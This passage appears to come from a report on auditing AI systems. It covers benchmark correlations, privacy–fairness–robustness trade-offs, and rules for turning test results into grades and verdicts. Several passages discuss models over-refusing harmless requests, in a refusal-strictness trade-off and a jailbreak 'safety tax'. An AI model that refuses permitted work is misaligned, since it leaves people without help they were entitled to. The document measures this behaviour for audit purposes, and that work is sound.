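The way researchers scored answers had a surprisingly large effect on which benchmarks correlated. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, while others have a language model judge free-form answers. Two benchmarks were more likely to correlate if they shared a scoring format than if they measured the same concept. Similarly, results on race and gender from one benchmark were more alike than results on gender from two different benchmarks. An auditor who sees high correlations might therefore conclude that two dimensions are related when the correlations come from similar test designs.

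Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that just reasons badly. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so an auditor who accepts it may have almost no evidence on fairness.

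Researchers can also use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77 per cent. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

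The strictness factor contains a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model could score better on the first two just by refusing more requests of all kinds.

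It is less clear that the other two factors measure what their names suggest. The two benchmarks behind contextual harm are the only two of the eight that researchers score by searching answers for certain strings. Language models judge the answers on all four benchmarks in the strictness group, and the two truthfulness benchmarks use other automatic scorers. Given what Desai and colleagues found about scoring formats, some of the separation between the factors may come from these different scoring methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

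*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 121 models and 46 tests in nine areas. The models include GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, which their developers have since replaced. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) had a correlation of −0.39 with answering harmless requests (95 per cent confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). Deniz and colleagues call this a "safety tax", but the correlation explains only about 15 per cent of the variation in either score. Some models largely avoid the trade-off. GPT-5, for example, scored 90.2 on resisting jailbreaks and 87.9 on answering harmless requests.

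Privacy scores were mostly unrelated to scores in the other areas, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13, although the correlation with safety alignment was 0.38. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong negative correlation between privacy and capability benchmarks. The results may differ because the two teams counted different things as privacy. The aiXamine score averages tests of whether a model leaks memorised data with tests of its judgement about what is private, and more capable models could do worse on the first and better on the second.

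### Private training and small groups

Experiments that change one thing about a system are better evidence of a trade-off than comparisons between finished models, which differ in many ways. Researchers have run many such experiments on privacy and fairness.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what a system reveals. In training, developers usually enforce it by capping each record's influence and adding random noise, which distorts what the model learns about small groups more than what it learns about large ones. Suppose the bank adds a random error of up to five to the number of defaults it publishes for each group. If 100 of 1,000 older borrowers defaulted, the published rate will be between 9.5 and 10.5 per cent. If 5 of 50 young borrowers defaulted, it could be between zero and 20 per cent.

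According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), researchers reported in 2019 that private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. Others replied in 2023 that this happened mainly when developers reused settings suited to ordinary training, and that proper tuning could avoid it. If so, an auditor who finds an accuracy gap between groups should ask how the developer tuned the private model before concluding that privacy made the gap unavoidable.

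More recent results also depend on the method. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) examines artificial records that imitate real ones. Modelling each group separately generally reduced the disparity between groups. Under strict privacy limits, however, it disadvantaged the minority when the groups differed in size. With a simpler method, privacy had no visible effect, probably because the method's approximations caused larger errors than the privacy limits did.

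Minority subgroups can also face greater privacy risks without protection. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence that removes training examples likely to expose private information. On a set of coloured images of digits, the defence removed more examples from minority subgroups, and the model became less useful for them.

The researchers then switched off the defence, planted a record in the training data and measured how well an auditor could detect it. The estimated leakage, on the differential privacy scale, was at least 1.145 for a minority record and 0.043 for a majority one. This means that including the minority record could make some outcome roughly 3.1 times as likely, compared with 1.04 times for the majority record. The images were artificial, so the figures wouldn't carry over to loans, but they suggest that an auditor should measure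 leakage separately for each group.

Private training can also appear to improve fairness. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) measured bias in four ways. Private training reduced stereotyping in how the model scored different sentences, but it didn't consistently reduce bias in the text the model wrote, its answers to questions, or its classifications of data in tables. The last three usually matter more for an audit because they are closer to what users experience.

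### Other changes to a single model

Developers often train chatbots by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how this affected toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. Training on general preferences didn't reliably improve all five, and it often made results worse. One reason may be that people comparing two answers don't notice when one contains a stranger's email address.

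Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can have a larger effect. Deniz and colleagues compared models that shared a base model but were distilled differently. One method, used for DeepSeek's R1 models, cut resistance to manipulated inputs from 56.9 to 2.6 on a 100-point scale. Another method improved resistance for one base model and moderately reduced it for another. They argue that the R1 method trains the smaller model to copy the stronger one's answers without correcting the smaller model's own, which leaves it overconfident and easily thrown off by small changes.

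A newer model can also score higher overall but lower on one dimension. When Deniz and colleagues compared successive generations in seven model families, privacy scores fell by at least two points in five of them. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o but 21.7 points lower on privacy. Grok 4 improved on both, so the loss isn't inevitable. These comparisons can't show why privacy scores fell, because developers change many things between generations.

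*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) examined pruning, which removes some of a model's internal connections to make it smaller. One pruned version of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B scored 54.5 per cent on fairness, up from 44.7, but its scores for ethics, privacy and robustness all fell. The other four pruned versions scored lower on all four dimensions. The one gain in fairness may not be real progress, because a damaged model can look fairer when it has become less able to tell cases apart.

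Robustness can also differ between groups. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares how safely models respond in English and in other languages, and finds that the gap varies by model family and language. People who write in some languages therefore get weaker protection from the same product.

The bank could have this problem even if it passes its income test, which allows at most one changed decision in 200. Suppose 10 decisions change among 9,000 older applicants and 30 change among 1,000 young ones. The overall rate is 0.4 per cent, which passes, but the rate for young applicants is 3 per cent, about 27 times the rate for older ones.

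Explanations can conflict with privacy. If the bank explains a refusal by showing the applicant the most similar past borrowers who defaulted, it may reveal those people's finances, even without their names. Explanations given to young applicants would be especially risky, because the training data contain few young borrowers and each one would be easier to recognise. The bank could instead tell the applicant what change would have led to approval, such as a smaller loan. But someone who collected many such answers could work out how the model makes decisions, which would help them manipulate it.

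Fairness and explainability don't obviously conflict, but they don't necessarily improve together. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshop papers on trustworthy language technology, describes methods that improved one without reliably improving the other.

### An audit tool for several dimensions

Most of these studies come from research rather than audits. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, AIES conference on AI ethics, 2025) presents a dashboard that covers fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, sustainability and legal compliance, and applies it to a credit case and a media case.

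The credit case uses the German Credit dataset, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. The team trained a decision tree, a model that decides through a series of simple questions, and applied several methods to make it fairer. The table shows the differences between groups in percentage points. The error gap is the larger of the gaps in wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

| What the method tries to equalise | Approval gap by age | Error gap by age | Approval gap by gender | Error gap by gender |
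|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 | 27.4 | 4.1 | 20.0 |
| Approval rates | 1.0 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 23.5 |
| Error rates | 0.4 | 29.5 | 0.6 | 5.8 |

Equalising error rates worked well for gender. For age, it almost eliminated the gap in approvals but slightly widened the gap in errors, which it was supposed to reduce. Teixeira and colleagues attribute this to the small number of young applicants. The dataset has only about 150 people under 25, and any test sample has fewer, so a few decisions can change these gaps by several points. The results still show that two measures within fairness can conflict as much as two separate dimensions.

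To test robustness, the team trained a second program to mislead the credit model by making small, believable changes to applications. They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good applicant above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. Their robustness figure is the ROC-AUC under attack divided by the normal ROC-AUC. The last column below shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives the attack, calculated by subtracting 50 from both values before dividing.

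| Model | Normal score | Score under attack | Robustness figure | Advantage over guessing that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.1 | 53.9 | 62.6% | 11% |
| Decision tree | 66.0 | 51.0 | 77.3% | 6% |
| Random forest | 90.6 | 60.3 | 66.6% | 25% |
| Support vector machine | 95.5 | 52.9 | 55.3% | 6% |
| Neural network | 89.2 | 55.7 | 62.5% | 15% |

The apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in Teixeira and colleagues' results depends on the baseline. By their measure, the least accurate model, a decision tree, is the most robust, and the most accurate model is the least robust. But under attack the decision tree is barely better than guessing. If robustness is measured relative to guessing, the tree is among the least robust models and the random forest is clearly the most robust. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model can get a high robustness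 score because it has little accuracy to lose, but they don't consider this a serious problem, since developers would probably reject such a model anyway. It matters more in a dashboard, where a reader may look at robustness alone.

They also conclude that reducing bias doesn't always preserve robustness. This is plausible, but their published tables contain no robustness results for a model after bias reduction, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. Their findings on explanations are inconsistent. In one passage they name gender as a determining factor in refusals, and in another they say it had little influence.

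The media case covers more than 16,000 English-language news articles about the war in Ukraine. The team measured how similarly different outlets covered the same events and treated unusually low similarity as a possible sign of misinformation. Russian and Ukrainian outlets differed considerably, as expected. But similarity is a weak measure of truth, because an outlet with an accurate exclusive story would also stand out, and outlets can all repeat the same mistake. The case examines news articles rather than an AI system's decisions, and it doesn't measure a trade-off between dimensions.

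The most useful recommendation for auditors is that developers of high-risk systems should document how each fix affects the other dimensions and justify their choice of fix. The bank would therefore repeat the robustness and privacy tests after every attempt to narrow the gap between age groups.

### Should correlated dimensions be merged?

There is a good case for merging tests that give nearly the same result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an average across benchmarks gives extra weight to whatever several of them measure. They reduced their eight benchmarks to three tests of 25 questions each, less than 2 per cent of the original questions. The short tests closely reproduced the original rankings for models they hadn't used to choose the questions, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. An auditor with a small budget could use the savings to test something nobody has tested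 yet.

Merging dimensions is riskier than merging tests, because scores that correlate across many systems can still differ widely in the one system an auditor usually examines. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between robustness to manipulated inputs and robustness to unfamiliar writing styles. If both scores follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of the models in the top half on one would be in the bottom half on the other, and an auditor needs to know whether the model being audited is one of them.

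A correlation between dimensions can also disappear when developers change how they build models. As long as better models tend to be both more accurate and more robust, a single "performance" score may seem sufficient. If a developer then switches to a form of distillation that preserves most of the accuracy but destroys the robustness, that score might hide the loss.

Evidence also supports the opposite conclusion, that dimensions must stay separate because a system can fail on one without failing on the others. GPT-5's overall score rose, so that score alone would not show its lower privacy score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that even HarmBench, a single safety benchmark, measures several factors that are related but not interchangeable.

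But separate failure is not enough to justify a separate dimension, because that standard would allow an almost unlimited number of them. Within jailbreak resistance alone, Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories, so every kind of jailbreak would need its own heading in the audit report. Low correlations can come from noisy tests or different scoring formats as well as from real differences between the things being measured.

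The parts of a useful dimension don't have to correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health, such as heart rate and breathing. Doctors combine the signs because each one matters to the same question, even if they vary independently. Fairness may work the same way. Accessibility for blind applicants and equal treatment of young applicants could be unrelated across lenders, but a bank might still want one team to be responsible for both.

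Correlations are therefore more useful for deciding which tests to run than for choosing headings. The study of safety across languages found that harm categories behaved largely as one factor, so a model that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse the others. This contrasts with the HarmBench result, perhaps because the two studies used different questions and models. An auditor who trusted the one-factor finding could test fewer kinds of harm in each language, but would still need to test each language.

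## How findings are combined into a grade or a verdict

The bank's board wants to know whether it can keep using the loan system. The system passed the income test, exceeded the limit on wrongful refusals and did tolerably on most other criteria. To answer the board, the auditor needs a rule for combining these results into a grade or a verdict. Two auditors who agree on every result can still reach opposite verdicts if their rules differ.

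*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) compares a summary score to a course grade, which combines a student's marks on assignments and tests, and warns that a summary can hide critical information. For example, a trainee pilot with excellent marks in navigation and meteorology could have a good average without being able to land.

### Four rules applied to the same scores

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that uses 19 public benchmarks to score AI models and their developers on four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. In the dashboard's overview, each developer's total is the unweighted average of its scores on the four risks, and xAI and Z.ai have almost the same total. The table applies other rules to the same scores, with invented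 weights and an invented pass mark.

| | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Cyber offence | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Loss of control | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| *Average* | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| *Weighted average, cyber offence counting double* | 61.9 | 59.6 |
| *Weighted average, manipulation counting double* | 55.9 | 57.0 |
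| *Worst result* | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| *Pass mark of 45 in every category* | Fail | Pass |

The average hides the two developers' different weaknesses. xAI's ten-point lead on cyber offence offsets its lower scores on loss of control and manipulation, but better results on cyberattacks don't help someone worried about manipulation. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) accepts averaging across datasets that measure the same narrow property, since there is usually no reason to prefer one of them. It objects to averaging across whole characteristics, such as privacy and fairness, because users may care more about some than others.

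A weighted average can take such preferences into account. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, explains that the weights in an average set how much a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. If cyber offence counts double, a gain of one point there cancels a loss of two points on manipulation. Someone who says that cyber offence is twice as important as manipulation may not have agreed to that trade-off.

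Emmerson and colleagues also let users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score and *w* is the weight the user chooses, the result is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and another has 60 and 20. With *w* at zero, the first model leads by 80 to 60. With *w* at one half, the second leads by about 69 to 57. There is a case for ranking the less capable model higher, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But with *w* at one, the model's behaviour no longer affects the result. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that weights depend on the setting and on who designs the score. It argues that providers should therefore declare and justify their weights in a standard format, so that oversight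 bodies can compare them.

Reporting only the worst result prevents strong results from offsetting weak ones, but it hides the other results. A developer with one score of 41 and three of 95 gets the same result as a developer with four scores of 41. The worst result also tends to fall as testers run more tests.

The dashboard's "worst-case" view shows this effect. Emmerson and colleagues altered each test item in four ways, such as changing its wording, and placed it in a simulated work setting. The average view uses a model's results under all five conditions. The worst-case view takes the lowest result for each item and averages those. Across 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points, and some models changed rank.

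Part of that fall is arithmetic. If a model answers safely 90 per cent of the time under each of five conditions, and the results are independent, it answers safely under all five only 59 per cent of the time, a fall of 31 percentage points without any particular weakness. Results on versions of the same item are probably related, so the real effect should be smaller. Faulty items also matter more under this rule, because any one of them could set a model's lowest result. A human rater found that 83 per cent of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm.

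With a separate pass mark for each category, a system needs an acceptable result in all of them, but a pass or fail doesn't show how far the system is from the mark. If the mark is 45, scores of 4 and 44 both fail, and a developer has no reason to improve a score of 46.

### From a probe to a grade at Eticas

Eticas mainly uses the worst result. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the chain from test to grade in five steps:

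1. The auditor runs a probe, which is a procedure for provoking a particular failure, and records what happens as a check.
2. A fixed formula turns the check into a metric value, such as the share of trials in which the model disclosed an email address.
3. Severity bands turn the metric value into a severity from 0 to 5.
4. The highest severity among the checks sets the grade for that risk, from A to E.
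5. The worst grade among the risks in a dimension, adjusted for how widespread the concerns are, gives the dimension's grade.

Their published example uses three probes of how often GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 model, disclosed email addresses.

| Examples in the prompt | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, so the grade is E. The auditor also adds the label "systemic" (the alternatives are "isolated" and "focal") because two of the three checks reached a severity of at least 3. Privacy also gets an E because this was the only privacy risk in the exercise. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say a representative grade would require testing the other privacy risks.

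The mean severity would be 3.3, which suggests a moderate problem. It would hide the finding a company most needs before using the model, that the model protected the addresses without pressure but usually disclosed them after a single example. This limits the argument for averaging results that concern the same narrow property. All three probes measured disclosure of email addresses, but they applied different amounts of pressure, so they weren't interchangeable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also keep different types of personal data apart, because pooling them could hide one type that leaks badly.

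The grade depends on the bands as much as on the rule. A rate of 51 per cent has a severity of 4 for disclosure but would have a severity of 5 for memorised data, which Eticas grades more strictly because people are less likely to know about the exposure. This difference in awareness is smaller when users enter someone else's data. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot, the applicant may know as little about it as someone whose data was in the training set.

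A grade based on the highest severity also depends on how tough the auditor's probes are. Adding a tougher probe can make the grade worse but never better. An auditor who had run only the probe without examples would have recorded a severity of 1. Grades from two audits are therefore comparable only if the auditors used similar probes. Eticas defines its metrics, bands and grading rules once for each class of system, which helps make grades comparable.

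The disclosure rates come from a 2023 benchmark, and OpenAI has replaced the model many times since. The rates illustrate the method but aren't evidence about today's models. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also use the benchmark as a substitute for an audit of a system in use.

### Averages with a veto

Some frameworks keep the average but let certain failures override it. In VDE SPEC 90012, Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert the grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6. The assessor averages the scores of the indicators under a criterion and rounds the result to get the criterion's grade. For example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, or a B. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to grade the value they belong to, such as fairness.

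Two kinds of indicator can override the average. If a "negative anchor" gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G. If a "positive anchor" gets an A, the whole criterion gets an A, unless a negative anchor gets a G. The assessor leaves out questions that don't apply to the system. If a product contains several models or datasets with different grades, the lowest grade counts.

The veto applies only at the criterion level. The three criteria for fairness are fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose the company that built the loan system gets a G for the first and an A for each of the others. The average is (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C. The company could do nothing to find or prevent discrimination and still get a respectable fairness grade by treating its data labellers well and using renewable energy. Hauschke and Hildebrandt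 don't combine the five values further, so a good privacy grade can't improve the result for fairness.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) examines a recording of everything an AI agent did during a task and gives ten scores out of 100, for things such as planning, use of tools and security. The total is a weighted average, with weights from 6 to 15 per cent. Because nine good scores could hide one severe failure, the framework caps the total at 30 if the score for security, for faithfulness to what the tools returned, or for consistent execution is 29.9 or lower.

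Because of the cap, a tiny change in one score can greatly change the total. Suppose an agent scores 100 on everything except security, which has a weight of 8 per cent. A security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, but a score of 29.9 caps the total at 30. A language model judges parts of the recording, so a difference that small could easily be noise.

The choice of scores that trigger the cap is also debatable. Nag and colleagues give one of the two highest weights to instruction integrity, which measures whether the user's instructions survived attempts to alter them, because they argue that a failure there invalidates every later stage. Yet a zero for instruction integrity does not itself trigger the cap, and it lowers the agent's total by only 15 points if the other nine scores are perfect. An attack that replaced the instructions would probably lower the security score as well, and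 might trigger the cap that way. Nag and colleagues say they still have to calibrate the weights against evidence.

They then average each model's totals over nine tasks, which can hide a failure again. A model with eight perfect totals and one capped at 30 would have a mean of 92.2, so Claude Sonnet 5's mean of 95.1 is too high to include a capped task. GPT-5's mean of 80.6 could include zero, one or two capped tasks.

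### Verdicts that need every part to pass

MISSION KI's standard bases the passing grade on the damage a failure could do. According to the OECD entry on the standard, each criterion must reach the level that its protection need implies, and a high need requires an A, the highest of four grades. A good result on transparency therefore can't make up for falling short on human oversight.

The entry describes the comparison once as applying to each criterion and once as applying to each of the six values, and the difference could change a verdict. Suppose the protection need for non-discrimination is high and its three criteria get an A, an A and a B. The system fails if every criterion has to reach an A, but passes if an assessor first averages the three grades and rounds the result to an A.

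Passing means the organisation's documented measures look appropriate for the protection need. The standard doesn't quantify the risk that remains, so two systems that pass could leave people exposed to different amounts of harm.

The Fraunhofer catalogue puts the remaining risk at the centre of the verdict. An unmet criterion doesn't automatically fail the system. The assessor carries the shortfall up from the risk area to the dimension. There the assessor considers the remaining risks together, in light of the protection requirement, and classifies them as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Poretschkin and colleagues then set these rules for the system as a whole:

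| Remaining risks in the dimensions examined | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All negligible | Trustworthy |
| Some non-negligible, and trade-offs plausibly make all of them unavoidable | May be judged trustworthy, with detailed reasons |
| Some non-negligible, without such a justification | Not trustworthy |
| Any unacceptable | Not trustworthy |

The loan system's gap in wrongful refusals was eight percentage points, against a limit of five. If the assessor considers the remaining risk unacceptable, the system fails regardless of its other results. If the assessor considers it non-negligible but acceptable, the bank has to show that a conflict with another dimension prevents it from doing better. It might argue that closing the gap would require much more personal data about young applicants. It would then also have to justify putting privacy first, given how much damage a failure on either dimension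 could do. The expense of retraining the model wouldn't be enough of a reason, because cost isn't one of the dimensions.

Under this rule, a system with one modest, avoidable risk fails, while a system with four larger risks can pass if the developer shows that trade-offs make them unavoidable. That makes sense if the verdict is partly about whether the developer did everything it reasonably could, but a young applicant loses the loan whether or not the risk was avoidable. Poretschkin and colleagues say that unavoidable risks must stay within reasonable limits, but they leave the assessor to set those limits.

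The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the assessor judges a risk to be unacceptable and a trade-off to be real. People who rated the severity of imagined harms in the *Farsight* study agreed barely more often than chance, so two assessors might well disagree about which risks are acceptable. Claims about trade-offs are easier to check, because an assessor can ask the developer to try other settings and show the results. Poretschkin and colleagues also want someone in the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

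### How overlap changes the weights in an average

When a question belongs to two dimensions, its answer counts twice in an average. The 15-question list that Dignum and colleagues condensed from the EU expert group's checklist can illustrate the size of this effect, although the averaging is added here and is not part of their list.

Suppose an assessor scores each answer, averages the answers within each dimension, and then takes a weighted average of the dimensions. If a dimension *d* has a weight of W(d) and contains n(d) questions, each question supplies 1/n(d) of that dimension's score, and so W(d)/n(d) of the total. A question in several dimensions receives a share from each:

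weight of question q = sum of W(d) / n(d) over every dimension d that contains q

With seven equally weighted dimensions, W(d) is always 1/7. Question 1 belongs to human agency, which has four questions, and to fairness, which has two. Its weight is

1/7 × 1/4 + 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/28 + 2/28 = 3/28

Question 3 belongs only to transparency, which has four questions, so its weight is 1/28. Question 1 therefore counts three times as much as question 3, although nobody decided that it was three times as important.

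| Questions | Where they belong | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 13 | One dimension with four questions and one with two | 3/28 (10.7%) |
| 5, 8, 9, 14 | One dimension with four questions and one with three | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| 4, 15 | One dimension with two questions | 1/14 (7.1%) |
| 2, 6, 7, 10, 11 | One dimension with three questions | 1/21 (4.8%) |
| 3, 12 | One dimension with four questions | 1/28 (3.6%) |

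The six questions that belong to two dimensions make up 40 per cent of the list but about 55 per cent of the total score. Weights also depend on how many questions each dimension has. Question 4 belongs only to fairness and question 3 only to transparency, but question 4 counts twice as much because fairness has half as many questions.

Some of the resulting weights are hard to defend. Question 5, on whether users get help and tutorials, has more weight than question 15, on whether they can contest a decision. If Dignum and colleagues had assigned question 5 only to human agency, and not also to societal well-being, its weight would have been 3.6 per cent instead of 8.3. Questions 9 and 14 would then have risen to 10.7 per cent each, because societal well-being would have had only two questions left. Reclassifying one question can therefore change the weights of others.

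The same thing can happen when dimensions with different names examine the same behaviour. In AgentAudit, an agent that keeps making the same pointless tool call can lose points for planning, tool selection and consistent execution. Together these three dimensions have a weight of 26 per cent, more than three times the weight of security.

Two questions can also count the same thing twice without sharing a label. As the OECD handbook explains, if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ always move together, the one thing they measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂. An auditor couldn't detect this with the formula for shared questions and would have to compare results from many systems.

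Overlap affects a worst-result rule much less, because repeating a bad result doesn't make it worse. It can still affect schemes that count failures. If a scheme adjusts for breadth, as Eticas does for its dimension grades, one fault listed under two risks could make a problem look more widespread. With separate pass marks, a shared fault can make a system fail on two dimensions, which looks worse to a reader even though one failure was enough. If the two dimensions have different protection needs, the same evidence may be good enough for one but not the other.

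### Remedies and what they cost

An assessor can avoid counting shared questions twice by averaging all 15 answers directly, which gives each a weight of 6.7 per cent. But the dimensions then have unequal weights. Privacy has three questions, none of them shared, so it accounts for a fifth of the total. If shared questions count half towards each of their dimensions, fairness accounts for a tenth. With this list, the assessor can give equal weight to every question or to every dimension, but not both. The choice depends on whether the number of questions reflects how much a dimension matters or only how easy it was to think of questions about it.

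Builders of composite indices often look for indicators that correlate strongly, then drop one or reduce the weights of both. Dropping one also makes the index shorter and easier to understand. But correlated indicators may still measure different things. The OECD handbook gives the example of an index of how ready countries were for electronic business. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but a firm can use the internet without having a website. Different measures of the same broad subject will almost always correlate somewhat, so the builder has to decide how much correlation is too much. The handbook advises against leaving that decision to statistics alone.

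Another option is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. If the loan system scored 90 on three dimensions and 10 on fairness, its ordinary average would be 70 and its geometric mean about 52. Raising the fairness score to 20 would add 2.5 points to the average but almost 10 to the geometric mean, giving the bank a stronger reason to fix its worst problem. Good scores can still make up for bad ones, and the result depends heavily on where the scale starts. In VDE SPEC 90012 the best grade has a score of 0, so a single A would bring the geometric mean to 0. An assessor would have to renumber the grades first, and the choice of numbers would affect the result.

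The OECD handbook rejects both kinds of mean when no amount of success on one goal should make up for failure on another. It describes methods that compare candidates goal by goal and look for the ranking that best fits all the comparisons. In their basic form, these methods use only the order of the candidates on each goal and ignore the size of the differences. They also become slow as the number of candidates grows, since even 18 models have about 6.4 quadrillion possible orders. In most audits, the auditor has only one system and nothing to rank it against, so separate pass marks are more practical.

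If an average is still necessary, somebody has to choose the weights, even if the choice is to make them equal. The handbook warns that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement. In one method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the items, giving more to those they consider more important. This works for up to about 10 or 12 items, so a panel could use it to weight the EU expert group's seven requirements but would struggle with the 15 questions.

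An auditor can avoid many of these problems by averaging results only where a good one makes up for a bad one. It is reasonable to average ten measurements of the loan system's response time, but not to average its accuracy with its protection of borrowers' records, because an applicant whose finances become public gets no benefit from the model's accuracy.

The auditor should also repeat the calculation with other plausible weights and rules, which the handbook calls sensitivity analysis. If the loan system passes under all of them, the board needn't worry much about the choice. If it passes only under a plain average, the board should know that before relying on the verdict. This extra analysis makes the report longer and less decisive.

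Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard lets the public do this kind of checking. The researchers asked 21 people to explore it and rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, and 17 said they could tell which rule was in use, but only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent. The sample was small and made up of people who were easy to recruit, and the researchers did not test their understanding.

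## How one framework is mapped onto another

Suppose the company that sold the bank its loan system has to report the finding about young borrowers to a certifier who works from ISO/IEC 42001, an American customer who uses the NIST framework, and a European regulator who applies the AI Act. The company can look up where the finding belongs in each framework by using a crosswalk, a table that links the items of one framework to those of another. How far it can trust the result depends on how the links were made.

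### How a mapper makes the links

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe NIST's method for mapping one framework onto another in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They developed it for cybersecurity and privacy but expect it to work for other subjects. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why. A company that wants to know whether meeting one standard helps it meet another needs different links from a company that only wants further reading.

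The mapper then chooses the unit to map, such as a clause, a control or a risk. Large units are quick to map but give vague results. NIST's (2023) crosswalk to AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework, paired a single item about risk policies with criteria under nine headings, so anyone who looked up that item would have to read much of AI Verify. Small units are more useful but take longer. Scarfone and colleagues advise against mapping a thousand detailed items just because it is possible.

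When pairing items, the mapper should keep only the strongest direct links, since a table with every faint connection is of little use. Each link also needs a label for the kind of relationship. In one of the schemes that Scarfone and colleagues describe, an item can support another as one way of achieving it, as a necessary part of it, or as a prerequisite. For the loan system, comparing refusals by age is one way of evaluating fairness, and recording applicants' ages is a prerequisite for that comparison. Many existing crosswalks have no labels, so users have to read both documents to find out what a link means.

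Finally, the mapper records the reason for linking two clauses, which can be similar in wording, in meaning or in the result of carrying them out. For example, two clauses may both require a "regular review" but be similar only in wording, because one concerns the model and the other the company's policies.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a governance framework for AI in road transport, replaces some of this judgement with three tests: whether both requirements demand the same action on the same thing, whether one document would satisfy an assessor who asked about either, and whether everyone who meets one requirement also meets the other. Someone still has to decide what counts as the same action. The framework's worked example starts with twelve requirements that all concern datasets but demand different actions, so the first test separates making the data complete and representative from checking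 for unfair bias. In the loan system, the number of young borrowers in the training data would be evidence for the first action, and the gap in wrongful refusals would be evidence for the second.

### The five match types

Galdon Clavell and colleagues label their links with a vocabulary called SKOS, from the web standards body W3C. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five types of match between an item A in one list and an item B in another:

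- **Exact:** people can very probably use A and B interchangeably across a wide range of searches.
- **Close:** A and B are similar enough to be interchangeable in some searches.
- **Broader:** B is broader than A.
- **Narrower:** B is narrower than A.
- **Related:** A and B are associated, but neither contains the other.

W3C wrote these definitions to help people find information. An exact match between A and B means that someone searching for A will probably also want what is filed under B. A company that has satisfied A may still not have satisfied B.

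Only exact matches can be chained. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software that follows the standard will treat A and C as an exact match too. W3C doesn't allow chaining for close matches because small differences add up. Suppose each item consists of ten conditions, and two items are a close match if they share at least eight. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C may share only six, and after five such links the first and last items may have nothing in common.

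Broader, narrower and related matches don't chain under the standard either. Software also can't infer a broader match from an exact match followed by a broader one, although a human reader might reasonably do so.

### Two entries in the Eticas taxonomy

Galdon Clavell and colleagues link the leakage of personal data to seven frameworks:

| Framework | Linked item | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | Control on preventing leaks of personal data | Exact |
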